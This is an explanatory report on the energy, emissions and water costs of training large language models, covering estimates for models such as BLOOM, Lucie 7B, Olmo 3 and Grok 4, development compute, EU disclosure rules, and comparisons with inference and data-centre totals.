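Training a large model doesn't always produce high emissions. Stanford HAI lists 301 tonnes for GLM-130B (2022, 130 billion parameters) and 597 tonnes for DeepSeek-V3 (2024, 671 billion parameters), both Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but its listed emissions are a fifteenth as high, partly because its mixture-of-experts design needs less computation per token.

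Raza and colleagues estimate a similar 545 tonnes for DeepSeek-V3, based on the GPU-hours its developer disclosed. But they assume its H800 chips draw 350 watts, half the rating of the closely related H100. If the chips were the 700-watt version, the estimate would double to about 1,090 tonnes, an eighth of Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

Such estimates can differ widely. For Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023, Stanford HAI gives 2,973 tonnes, while Raza and colleagues give about 1,200. A difference of a few hundred tonnes between two models' inferred figures is therefore weak evidence of which model emitted less.

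### A life-cycle assessment of Lucie 7B

A life-cycle assessment counts a product's environmental effects from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) covers a seven-billion-parameter model that a French consortium built to work well in European languages. Like BLOOM, Lucie trained on Jean Zay, but on a newer section with 1,456 H100s. One of the three authors works at the centre that runs the machine, which gave the study access to metered electricity data.

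The estimate for Lucie starts with a year's emissions for the whole H100 section. Electricity accounted for 223.5 tonnes. Another 194.2 tonnes came mostly from manufacturing the equipment, spread over its life, and the rest from refrigerant leaks and diesel for emergency generators. Dividing the total by the 11.39 million GPU-hours that researchers used that year gives 36.7 grams per GPU-hour, or 21.1 tonnes for Lucie's 574,564 GPU-hours.

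Manufacturing makes up an unusually large share, 46 percent, because French electricity emitted only 21.7 grams per kWh. At the carbon intensity that Epoch AI assumes for Grok 4, the same training would have emitted more than 260 tonnes. The GPUs account for only about 11 percent of the manufacturing emissions. The rest comes from the computers around them, storage, cooling and power equipment.

The result also depends on how long the equipment lasts. Léobet and colleagues assume ten years for the computers, six of intensive use and four of lighter work. With a five-year life, the total would rise to about 25 tonnes. They exclude maintenance work, staff and the building, which is more than 50 years old, and treat transport as negligible. The study has not had the full critical review set out in the international standard for such assessments.

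Léobet and colleagues estimate that about 76 cubic metres of water evaporated on site for Lucie, which is 5 percent of the centre's annual 1,500. Lucie used 5 percent of the H100 section's GPU-hours, but that section uses less than half of the centre's electricity, so dividing the water by electricity instead gives about 36 cubic metres. Their total leaves out the water used to generate the power, which would come to roughly 450 cubic metres at the 0.86 litres per kWh they cite for French electricity.

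Jean Zay also sends some of its waste heat to a district heating network, enough for about 1,500 new homes. The assessment reports this separately and does not deduct it from the 21.1 tonnes.

### Mistral's assessment of Mistral Large 2

The French company Mistral AI commissioned a life-cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2, its 123-billion-parameter model. The consultancy Carbone 4 did the work with support from the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kg of antimony equivalent. Antimony equivalent measures the depletion of metals and minerals, weighting each by its scarcity relative to antimony.

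It's unclear how much of this is training. Mistral AI describes the figures as the footprint of training the model, but says in the same sentence that they are as of January 2025, "after 18 months of usage". The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* takes them to mean training plus 18 months of operation. The model cannot have been in use for 18 months by then, because Mistral released it in July 2024. The 18 months probably include development.

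Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* supports the broader reading, since it says the study covers every phase from hardware manufacturing to training and inference. It identifies electricity for training and inference as the main source of emissions, without separating the two.

Mistral AI estimates that a 400-token answer from its assistant emits 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent. At that rate, it would take about 18 billion answers, or 100 million a day for six months, to reach 20,400 tonnes. This rough calculation suggests that training and hardware make up a large part of the total, but Mistral hasn't published the model's usage.

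Mistral AI's assessment is still broader than anything Meta or OpenAI has published for a single model. It uses location-based carbon accounting and includes the rest of the data centre as well as the GPUs. Mistral AI calls it a first approximation, mainly because there is no reliable inventory of the impacts of making a GPU. Carbone 4 also criticises this gap and asks NVIDIA for more data.

### The estimates side by side

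The table gives location-based or grid-average emissions. "Inferred" means that the estimator had no measurements from the developer.

| Model and year | Emissions, tCO2e | Source and basis | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, 2019 | 284 | Strubell and colleagues, inferred | Electricity for the whole search |
| The same search, corrected | 3.2 | Patterson and colleagues, measured power | Electricity for the whole search |
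| GPT-3, 2020 | 552 | Patterson and colleagues, measured power, assumed grid | Data-centre electricity, final run |
| BLOOM, 2022 | 24.7 | Luccioni and colleagues, logged hours, rated power | GPU electricity, final run |
| BLOOM, 2022 | 50.5 | Luccioni and colleagues, partly measured | Adds idle power and hardware |
| GLM-130B, 2022 | 301 | Stanford HAI, estimated | Electricity, probably GPUs only |
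| GPT-4, 2023 | 5,184 | Stanford HAI, inferred | Electricity, probably GPUs only |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 15,000 | Morand and colleagues, inferred | Data-centre electricity and hardware |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 545 | Raza and colleagues, disclosed hours, assumed power | GPU electricity and PUE |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 8,930 | Meta, logged hours, rated power | GPU electricity and PUE |
| Mistral Large 2, 2024 | 20,400 | Carbone 4 for Mistral, company data | Training, hardware and some use |
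| Lucie 7B, assessed 2026 | 21.1 | Léobet and colleagues, metered electricity | Data-centre electricity and hardware |
| Llama 4, 2025 | 1,999 | Meta, own estimate | Electricity, openly released models |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 72,816 | Stanford HAI, inferred | Electricity, probably GPUs only |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 154,000 | Epoch AI, inferred | Data-centre electricity |

None of these models came out in 2026. Stanford HAI's list ends with Grok 4. According to the HAI report, power data are missing for many of the newest models because their developers disclose little.

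### Which comparisons are fair

Many published footprints are not comparable because they rely on different methods of measuring power and different grid data. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025), a review of measurement methods, adds that researchers also disagree about where training begins and ends. It is usually safer to compare runs by GPU-hours or electricity, which depend on fewer of these choices than the final footprint does.

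Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 405B were both trained on H100s, so their GPU-hours are directly comparable. Grok 4 took eight times as many, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Epoch AI's emissions figure for Grok 4, 154,000 tonnes, is about 17 times Meta's figure of 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B. The remaining factor of about two comes from Epoch AI's fuller count of the data centre and from Grok 4's dirtier power supply.

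GPT-3 and BLOOM are similar in size, but in the table GPT-3's emissions are 22 times BLOOM's lower figure. GPT-3 used only 2.3 times as much electricity, measured across the whole data centre. Most of the gap in emissions comes from the American grid assumed for GPT-3, which was 7.5 times as carbon-intensive as the French one. Comparing emissions is a fair way to judge how much carbon each project released, but a poor guide to which team trained more efficiently.

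Changing the grid can reverse the ranking of two models by emissions. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, compares BLOOM with OPT, an earlier Meta model of the same size. It gives 27 tonnes for BLOOM and 82 for OPT on the grids where they were trained. When the paper applies the American average of 0.385 kg per kWh to both, BLOOM comes to about 180 tonnes and OPT to about 140.

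Léobet and colleagues decline to rank Lucie against Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with the same number of parameters and reported emissions of about 31 tonnes. They are right to be cautious, because Lucie's figure is lower, at 21.1 tonnes including manufacturing, but its electricity alone would have emitted about 200 tonnes on the average American grid. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb, training Lucie on 2.3 trillion tokens should have taken about 68,000 H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation, but the project used more than eight times that. Either the chips ran far below their usual utilisation, or the total includes much more than one clean training run.

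BLOOM and Lucie are easier to compare because they were trained at the same centre. Training BLOOM used roughly 570 MWh of electricity and training Lucie roughly 520 MWh, although BLOOM has 25 times as many parameters and was trained on older chips. A small model can therefore take nearly as much electricity to train as a much larger one.

The emissions figures for Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 405B are hard to compare because they cover different things. Mistral's is more than twice as high for a model less than a third of the size, but it also includes hardware, the rest of the data centre and some use by customers. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that Mistral trains wastefully.

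Water figures are even harder to compare. Mistral's 281,000 cubic metres include water used in manufacturing, while Lucie's 76 cubic metres cover only evaporation at the data centre. Raza and colleagues calculated 40,000 to 88,000 cubic metres for Llama 3.1 405B by multiplying its estimated electricity use by a standard range of 1.8 to 4.0 litres per kWh. Their estimate does not use data on water consumption at Meta's data centres.

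## Costs outside the final training run and the rules on disclosing them

Nearly all published figures for well-known models cover only the final training run. The work around that run often takes more compute than the run itself, and few developers report it.

### Trial runs, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers have to settle many choices by experiment before they commit a cluster to one long run. They train small models to find good settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. They compare data mixtures, such as ones with more or less computer code alongside web text, by training a model on each. They run ablations, in which they remove one component at a time to see whether it matters. Some runs fail, and the team has to fix the fault and start again.

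Developers also use compute to produce training material, such as synthetic data, which is text that an existing model generates to train another. They often discard much of this text. In reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, the model attempts problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to good answers. The released model goes through this stage once, but its developers may have tried many versions of the stage first.

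### The full cost of building Olmo 3

Morrison and colleagues published the most detailed public account of this work in May 2026. It covers Olmo 3, a family of openly released language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The models come in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version, which follows instructions directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers.

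Morrison and colleagues trained the models at a data centre in Texas. They estimated that the whole project used 12.3 GWh of electricity, based on the power readings and overhead factors described earlier. In the table below, the electricity figures for development and data generation are the reported emissions divided by the carbon intensity the team used.

| Category | GPU-hours | Electricity, MWh | Emissions, tCO2e | Water, kL |
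|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | 1,947 | 647 | 2,512 |
| Development | 6.85 million | 8,300 | 2,757 | 10,714 |
| Data generation | 4.87 million | 2,030 | 675 | 2,621 |
| Making the hardware | – | – | 172 | 40 |
| Total | 13.2 million | 12,300 | 4,251 | 15,887 |

The final runs caused 15 percent of the emissions. Excluding data generation, which ran on different chips, development took 82.2 percent of the GPU-hours and 80.9 percent of the GPU energy. If the laboratory had reported only its final runs, as most developers do, it would have understated the electricity used for training and development by a factor of about five.

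The data-generation figures are the least reliable. That work ran on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee whose AMD chips each contain two processors, and Morrison and colleagues count each processor as one GPU drawing 200 watts. Multiplying the hours by 200 watts and the Texas factors for overhead and carbon intensity gives exactly the reported 675 tonnes, and using the Texas water factor gives the reported 2,621 kilolitres. So they seem to have applied the cooling, power supply and water use of a Texas data centre to Frontier. The hardware figure has a similar flaw, because it matches a calculation that counts each half of an AMD chip as a whole H100.

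These shortcuts make little difference to the final runs' share of total emissions, which would stay between 13 and 17 percent even if the true emissions from data generation were half or double the reported amount.

The development share varied by stage. Mid-training is a short stage after pretraining that uses carefully chosen data, and preference training teaches the model to favour the better of two answers.

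| Stage | GPU-hours, including final runs | Share spent on development | Share of all development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68.5% | 41% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 97.5% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.30 million | 92.9% | 4% |
| Preference training | 0.07 million | 97.1% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.9% | 19% |

Morrison and colleagues stress how much trial and error post-training needs, and development took more than 90 percent of the compute in each post-training stage. Those stages are small, however, and about three-quarters of all development compute went on pretraining and on finding the right data. A laboratory could therefore save the most compute by running fewer or smaller experiments in those two areas.

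### Why teaching a model to reason takes so much energy

Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 98 MWh, 17 times the 5.7 MWh used for its Instruct counterpart. The comparison excludes a shared round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

Nearly all of the gap comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and code. One group of GPUs, the generator, produces attempted solutions, and another, the trainer, uses these to adjust the model's parameters. The generator used 87 percent of the energy for post-training the Think model.

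Long attempts take a lot of computing time because a model writes one token at a time, each requiring another pass through the network. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel. The Think models' attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768. The generator had to produce new attempts throughout the process. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens for Think and 564 million for Instruct, a 33-fold difference.

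Long attempts also waste time because they finish at different moments and the slowest hold up the next step. This helps explain why the trainer's GPUs were idle for so much of the run, even though the team had put considerable effort into keeping them busy. One of its techniques, starting a new attempt as soon as another finishes, avoided an estimated 54 percent waste.

The 17-fold gap does not hold for the 7-billion-parameter models, where Think used only 1.8 times as much post-training energy as Instruct. At this size, the Instruct run used seven hours of generator time for every hour of trainer time, while the Think run used one, so energy use depends on how engineers set up a run as well as on the length of the answers. The generator figures for all four models work out to exactly 600 watts per GPU, which suggests that Morrison and colleagues used a single estimate instead of metering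 each run separately.

The gap is also much smaller as a share of all the electricity used in training. The two larger models share a base that took 1,515 MWh, so the finished Think model needed only about 6 percent more electricity than the finished Instruct model. Most of the computing for reinforcement learning went into the trials, which used 1.3 million GPU-hours, compared with 115,000 for the final runs. Reinforcement learning raised scores over the models from the previous stage by 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction following and by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning.

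### Whether Olmo 3 is typical

The same laboratory had published accounts for its earlier models a year before. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covered models with up to 13 billion parameters. It estimated total emissions of 493 tonnes, of which 312 came from final runs, 159 from 813 development runs, and 22 from making the hardware.

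The 2025 study found that development had about half the impact of training, which makes it about a third of the combined electricity use. Its share of GPU-hours was 41 percent. The 2026 study describes development in that earlier work as about 50 percent of total compute, so the rise to 82.2 percent is steeper than the 2026 study suggests.

The 2026 emissions total is more than eight times the 2025 total, but for 2025 Morrison, Na and colleagues counted only GPU power and cooling, not the rest of the server. Applying the 2026 allowance for servers to their figures raises the 2025 total to about 840 tonnes, which reduces the increase to a factor of five.

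Morrison and colleagues attribute the larger development share to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Their figures support this only weakly. The 2025 work already included pretraining, mid-training and data mixing, and for those stages alone the development share in Olmo 3 was 79 percent. Adding all of post-training raises it by less than three percentage points. The increase came mainly from the laboratory running far more experiments on the stages it already had.

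Financial records point to a similar pattern at companies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. When they listed their shares in January 2026, the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed spending $216 million and $141 million on it respectively, each over a 12-month period.

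The listing documents did not state how much the companies spent on final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated each released model's training computation, converted it into GPU-hours and assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2 percent, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's disclosed total covers only compute from outside suppliers, so counting any research on its own machines would lower its share.

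Morrison and colleagues treat these results as support for their own. The agreement is encouraging because one study counted GPU-hours and the other dollars, but their categories differ. Denain and Wu's totals include synthetic data and basic research, while the 82.2 percent leaves out data generation. With data generation included, everything outside Olmo 3's final runs used about 84 percent of the electricity, which is within the companies' range of 77 to 90 percent.

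### Why spending is a poor measure of energy

The companies' percentages measure spending, and electricity is a small part of what compute costs. An H100 and its share of the data centre use about 1.35 kWh an hour. At 10 cents per kWh, that electricity costs less than 14 cents, while renting the chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Most of the rest pays for the chips, the building and the supplier's profit, so two companies with equal bills could use quite different amounts of electricity.

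Idle time makes the mismatch worse. A rented GPU costs the same whether or not it is working, but it draws much less power when idle. Denain and Wu note that research tends to use chips less fully than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments. If final runs took 10 percent of spending, and research GPUs averaged 60 percent of the power of GPUs in a final run, final runs would use about 16 percent of the electricity. The difference was much smaller for Olmo 3, whose final runs took 17.8 percent of GPU-hours and 19.1 percent of GPU energy, excluding data generation.

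Multiplying every published footprint by five or ten would be a mistake, because development often serves several models, as it did for the four in the Olmo 3 family, and other laboratories can reuse the lessons. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. Attributing all the experiments to one model would repeat the problem that Patterson and colleagues identified in the "five cars" estimate. An annual total for a whole laboratory avoids this problem because it counts each experiment once, without assigning it to a model.

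### What European law requires

Few laws require developers to work out these costs. The main one is the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, the best documented of all, took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so the model is probably exempt. The one-billion-parameter student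 model described earlier is far below both thresholds.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the European market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments passed in July 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement for general-purpose models still began as planned. The EU's AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

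The public does not see the energy figures. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice record them in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, in megawatt-hours and to at least two significant figures. They disclose them only when the AI Office requests them, for itself or for a national authority, and the officials must then protect trade secrets. Businesses that build products on the model have no right to the energy figure under the form. For everyday use, providers report the computation used in a benchmark task, not the electricity.

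The form also leaves unclear whether "energy used for training" includes development. The closest official guidance, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), covers computation rather than energy. To decide whether a model passes the systemic-risk threshold, providers must count the computation used to generate any synthetic data that they keep private, including samples they discard. They need not count exploratory research, or failed experiments with synthetic data, if only the staff learned anything from them. This exclusion is reasonable for identifying capable models but would be a poor rule for environmental accounts. If providers apply it to energy, they could leave out most of what the Olmo 3 study classed as development.

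The Commission may still settle the question. In 2026 it consulted companies and researchers on how to measure energy use in training and everyday operation, as Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes. The results could lead to an energy and emissions label for AI.

Separate EU rules require large data centres to publish information on their energy performance, and a draft regulation from the European Commission (2026) would add a common sustainability rating. These figures would include the electricity used for failed runs and experiments. But they cover whole sites within the EU, so they cannot show how much electricity was used for any one model, or for AI overall.

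### Voluntary standards

Outside the EU's rules, disclosure is mostly voluntary. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, reviewed international frameworks and found that most are non-binding or lack enforceable measures. Under a G7 reporting scheme, 18 of the first 20 responses mentioned energy or the environment, but each organisation could largely choose its own measures. The engineering association IEEE is developing a standard, P7100, for measuring the environmental impact of AI models, including training and use. Existing international standards for data centres do not separate AI from other computing.

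France has a more specific framework, SPEC 2314 on "frugal AI", which AFNOR, the national standards body, published in 2024. As Léobet and colleagues describe it, the framework divides the life of an AI system into seven phases: data, design, training, validation, deployment, use and end of life. It gives high priority to two environmental indicators and medium priority to four more, so that a developer cannot look only at carbon.

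Their assessment of the Lucie model applies the framework to the phases from data to validation and leaves deployment and use for a later report. It includes steps that most developers ignore, such as converting the training text into tokens, which took about 15,000 processor-hours and emitted only 15 kg. It gives figures for carbon, water and energy but only describes ocean acidification, fine particles and ionising radiation. Even a willing developer with metered data could therefore apply only part of the framework.

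### Reporting in research papers

In *Carbon Footprint Reporting Should Be Routine in Machine Learning Research*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Chiu (2026) argues that academic conferences should require these figures as a condition of publication. Of the 1,000 ICML 2025 papers Chiu surveyed, 57.3 percent gave some information about compute, compared with 17 percent of 100 papers sampled from another leading conference in 2019. Only 9 percent of the ICML papers reported energy and 5.9 percent carbon. The paper's slides open with a carbon figure of 1.8 percent, but this is the share of papers that reported compute, energy and carbon together.

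Chiu wants researchers to report their total energy use, carbon emissions, grid carbon intensity, PUE and the region where they ran the work. Conferences would first add optional fields to their submission forms, then publish overall statistics, and finally expect full reporting for large runs. Raza and colleagues propose a similar addition to conferences' reproducibility checklists, with lighter requirements for small studies. They also want developers to track the footprints of adapted models.

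Such rules could burden researchers who have little money or rely on an unusually dirty power grid. Chiu calculates that 1,000 GPU-hours emit 6 kg of carbon in Quebec and 195 kg in Australia, so a carbon figure alone would make an Australian student look wasteful. The proposed remedy is to also report the energy used and the carbon the job would have emitted on a common reference grid. Chiu would also accept approximate estimates from free software, because an error of 20 or 30 percent is too small to obscure a tenfold difference.

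These safeguards seem adequate for small studies. A bigger weakness is that the list of five figures doesn't specify whether the total includes failed runs and trial settings. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (2026), written for researchers who model the Earth's climate and environment, is clearer. It warns that reporting only the final model systematically understates the footprint of the research. Adding a line with the GPU-hours for the whole project would fix the problem.

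### Reasons for withholding figures, and the replies

Commercial secrecy is the reason for withholding energy figures that European law recognises most clearly. A competitor who knows how much electricity a training run used can divide it by about 1.3 kWh to estimate the H100-hours, and from those estimate the computation and the cost. This is an argument against publishing figures for each run, but an annual total reveals much less, and MiniMax and Z.ai have already disclosed their annual compute spending to investors. Meta has gone further by publishing the GPU-hours for individual Llama models.

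A developer may also lack the data because it rents its chips from a company that does not share power readings. The EU's form lets a provider that cannot make an estimate enter "N/A" and explain what information it lacks. This looks too generous, since a customer that pays for chips by the hour can make a rough estimate from the hours it bought. Raza and colleagues would fill the remaining gaps by having cloud companies give customers the carbon intensity and water use of each job.

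Morrison and colleagues answer the objection that full accounts are impractical by noting that they produced one for a complicated project with several stages and models. They did most of the work on a single cluster, which must have made the accounting easier, and a company with dozens of sites would have more data to collect. They suggest that developers who can't manage a full breakdown report a single multiplier comparing development with the final run, which for Olmo 3 would be 4.6 in GPU-hours.

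A developer that reports more than its rivals also risks looking worse. Olmo 3's total of 4,251 tonnes is more than twice the 1,999 tonnes that Meta reports for its Llama 4 models, although Olmo 3's final runs emitted only 647 tonnes. Voluntary reporting does little to remove this disadvantage, because each developer can choose what to count.

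## How large training is beside everyday use of AI and the wider economy

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 154,000 tonnes, far more than a household emits and far less than an airline does. Stanford HAI's estimate is lower, at 72,816 tonnes, which its *Inside the AI Index* equates to driving about 17,000 cars for a year. Comparisons with cars convey size but do little to show whether training is a large part of AI's footprint, or whether AI is a large part of the wider economy's.

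### Training against everyday use

Few direct measurements exist of how AI companies divide their energy between training and inference, so the best recent evidence comes from estimates of how many chips exist and who uses them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 had the computing power of roughly 12 to 16 million H100s. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which would have occupied all of that capacity for 15 to 21 hours.

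The blogger Masley writes in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* that Grok 4 was probably the largest training run up to that time. Even 20 runs of that size would use less than 5 percent of a year's AI computing at the end-of-2025 level, so the final training runs of leading models are a small part of what AI chips do.

The research behind those runs could take a much larger share. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. If the same ratio held for 20 runs as large as Grok 4, research and training together would use 35 to 47 percent of the world's capacity. Twenty is a deliberately high number, since few companies can afford even one such run. But the calculation shows that training could account for a few percent of AI computing or nearly half, depending on whether "training" includes the research.

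Epoch AI's figures for individual companies don't separate training from inference either. They suggest that OpenAI's research, training and inference together used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This omits the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which would add around 25 percent to OpenAI's total, all of it inference. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute between them. Some of the rest runs systems unrelated to chatbots, such as the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements, which used roughly half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025.

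Another way to compare training with use is to count how many chatbot queries would emit as much CO2 as one training run. Google has estimated that a median text query to its Gemini app emits 0.03 grams of CO2 and uses less energy than nine seconds of television, according to *Data centers are more easier on the environment than you might think*. At that rate, 5.1 trillion queries would emit as much as training Grok 4 did (154,000 tonnes).

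That answer is probably too high. A television that draws 100 watts uses 0.25 watt-hours in nine seconds. If a query uses about that much, emissions of 0.03 grams imply a carbon intensity of 0.12 kg per kWh, a third of the American average. Google probably credited itself for the clean power it buys, whereas the Grok 4 estimate includes the gas burned to run the chips. Comparing electricity use instead of emissions avoids this mismatch and gives 1.2 trillion queries.

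The table adds a third version, based on Mistral AI's figure for a 400-token answer. The last column assumes that each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users (the number Masley gives) asks 20 questions a week, for a total of 18 billion.

| Cost of one query | Queries equal to Grok 4's final run | Time to reach that number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 g CO2 (Google) | 5.1 trillion | 5.5 years |
| 0.25 Wh (from the television comparison) | 1.2 trillion | 16 months |
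| 1.14 g CO2e (Mistral AI) | 135 billion | 7.5 weeks |

The middle row is the fairest, but all three describe ordinary text questions. A model that reasons at length or works on software for an hour uses far more energy per request, so a company with many such customers would pass the training total much sooner. But the energy needed for a given task has been falling by at least a factor of ten a year, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) analysis reported by Enlit World.

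Bender and colleagues suggested in 2021 that running a model could eventually use more energy than training it. This looks right for the most popular products, but it doesn't hold for most research models. Training Lucie 7B took roughly 520 MWh, as much energy as about two billion queries at 0.25 watt-hours each. If 100,000 users each asked 20 questions a week, they would take 20 years to ask that many. For a model that few people use, training and development account for nearly all of the footprint.

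### Data centres as a whole

Totals for data centres are better known than their breakdown, but they include much besides AI, such as file storage, video and business software. None of the totals below measures training alone.

The most detailed American estimate comes from a Harvard study published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026), by the study's senior author, explains that no authoritative public list of the largest data centres existed. The team compiled its own list of 403 and checked each one against satellite images. It could not observe how hard the machines were working, so it modelled several levels of activity between May 2024 and April 2025. It then estimated each site's carbon dioxide emissions using the mix of power plants on the regional grid.

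WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives central estimates for US data centers of 82 TWh of electricity (range 68 to 99) and 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 (range 21 to 31). The electricity was about 1.8 percent of American consumption, and Virginia accounted for a quarter of the 82 TWh. Several outside experts told the Associated Press that the conclusions were realistic and that modelling was reasonable, given how little companies disclose.

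Because the method uses average carbon intensities, not marginal ones, it doesn't estimate how much emissions would fall if the sites closed.

### Why the Harvard estimate fell by half

An earlier manuscript of the study, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues' *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, reported a figure twice as high, more than 52 million tonnes, for the same 403 sites and 12 months. The carbon intensities and the last row in the table are calculated from the reported numbers.

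| | Manuscript | Published study |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 93.66 TWh | 82 TWh |
| CO2 | over 52 million tonnes | 25.7 million tonnes |
| Carbon intensity | 561 g/kWh | 313 g/kWh |
| Share of electricity from fossil fuels | almost 60% | about 54% |
| CO2 per kWh of fossil-fuelled electricity | over 900 g | 580 g |

The electricity estimate fell by only 12 percent, while the carbon per kilowatt-hour fell by 44 percent, so most of the revision came from how the team converted electricity into emissions. It is unclear what changed in that step, but the published value is easier to believe because it fits the fuel mix Dominici gives, 38 percent gas and 15 percent coal. That mix works out at 312 grams per kWh, almost exactly the published intensity, if gas emits 490 grams per kWh (the value Epoch AI used for Grok 4) and coal emits 840 (SIGARCH's figure for West Virginia).

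The manuscript's figures are harder to explain. Fossil-fuelled electricity would emit more than 900 grams per kWh only if almost all of it came from coal, which is implausible for a country that burns so much gas. The published 25.7 million tonnes is the figure to cite, though it is still well above the last peer-reviewed estimate, 10.5 million tonnes for 2018.

### Worldwide totals

Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7 percent of global consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh for that year. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of the global total.

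Grok 4's final run, at about 310 GWh, comes to 0.064 percent of the 2025 figure. Twenty such runs would come to 1.3 percent.

Stanford HAI also reports that AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity, a figure that Quartz dates to the end of 2025. If the sites had drawn this maximum for a whole year, they would have used 259 TWh, a little over half of the IEA's total for all data centres. Actual use must have been lower, because servers are rarely all busy at once and some of the capacity opened during the year.

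Data centres' electricity use rose by 17 percent in 2025, compared with 3 percent for electricity use overall, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. AI-focused sites grew by 50 percent, according to Enlit World. By these figures, data centres accounted for about 70 TWh of the roughly 830 TWh increase in the world's electricity use, or around 8 percent, though they consumed under 2 percent of the total. In the United States, they accounted for about half of the growth, according to IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

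### The case that training emissions are small

Masley objects to comparing the emissions from training a chatbot with those from one person's car or flights. Because hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, Masley thinks its training should be compared with the manufacture of other products used on that scale. For GPT-4, Masley divides a high estimate of training emissions, 15,000 tonnes, by 100 to 200 million weekly users. This gives 75 to 150 grams per user, about as much as making a compact disc emits.

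Newer models are larger but have more users. Masley takes 80,000 tonnes as typical of the emissions from training a current leading model, and divides it by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users to get 89 grams each. Grok 4's 154,000 tonnes would come to 171 grams each if Grok had as many users as ChatGPT. Masley estimates that making a year's iPhone 16s emitted about 12 million tonnes, or 52 kg per phone. At that rate, iPhone production would emit as much as the 80,000-tonne training run in about two and a half days.

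This is a good argument for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, and it holds under much harsher assumptions. If development emitted ten times as much as the final run, the 89 grams would become about 0.9 kg, still less than a fiftieth of the emissions from making one phone. Asking twenty median questions a week for a year would use about 0.26 kWh, which adds roughly 100 grams on the average American grid.

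The argument is weaker for judging a developer's decision to train a model. The result depends heavily on the number of users, and Masley's figure for Grok 4 uses ChatGPT's user count. If 30 million people used Grok each week, the same training run would come to 5 kg per person. Several companies also train competing models and replace them every few months, so a person who uses three chatbots, each retrained twice a year, accounts for a share of six training runs a year instead of one.

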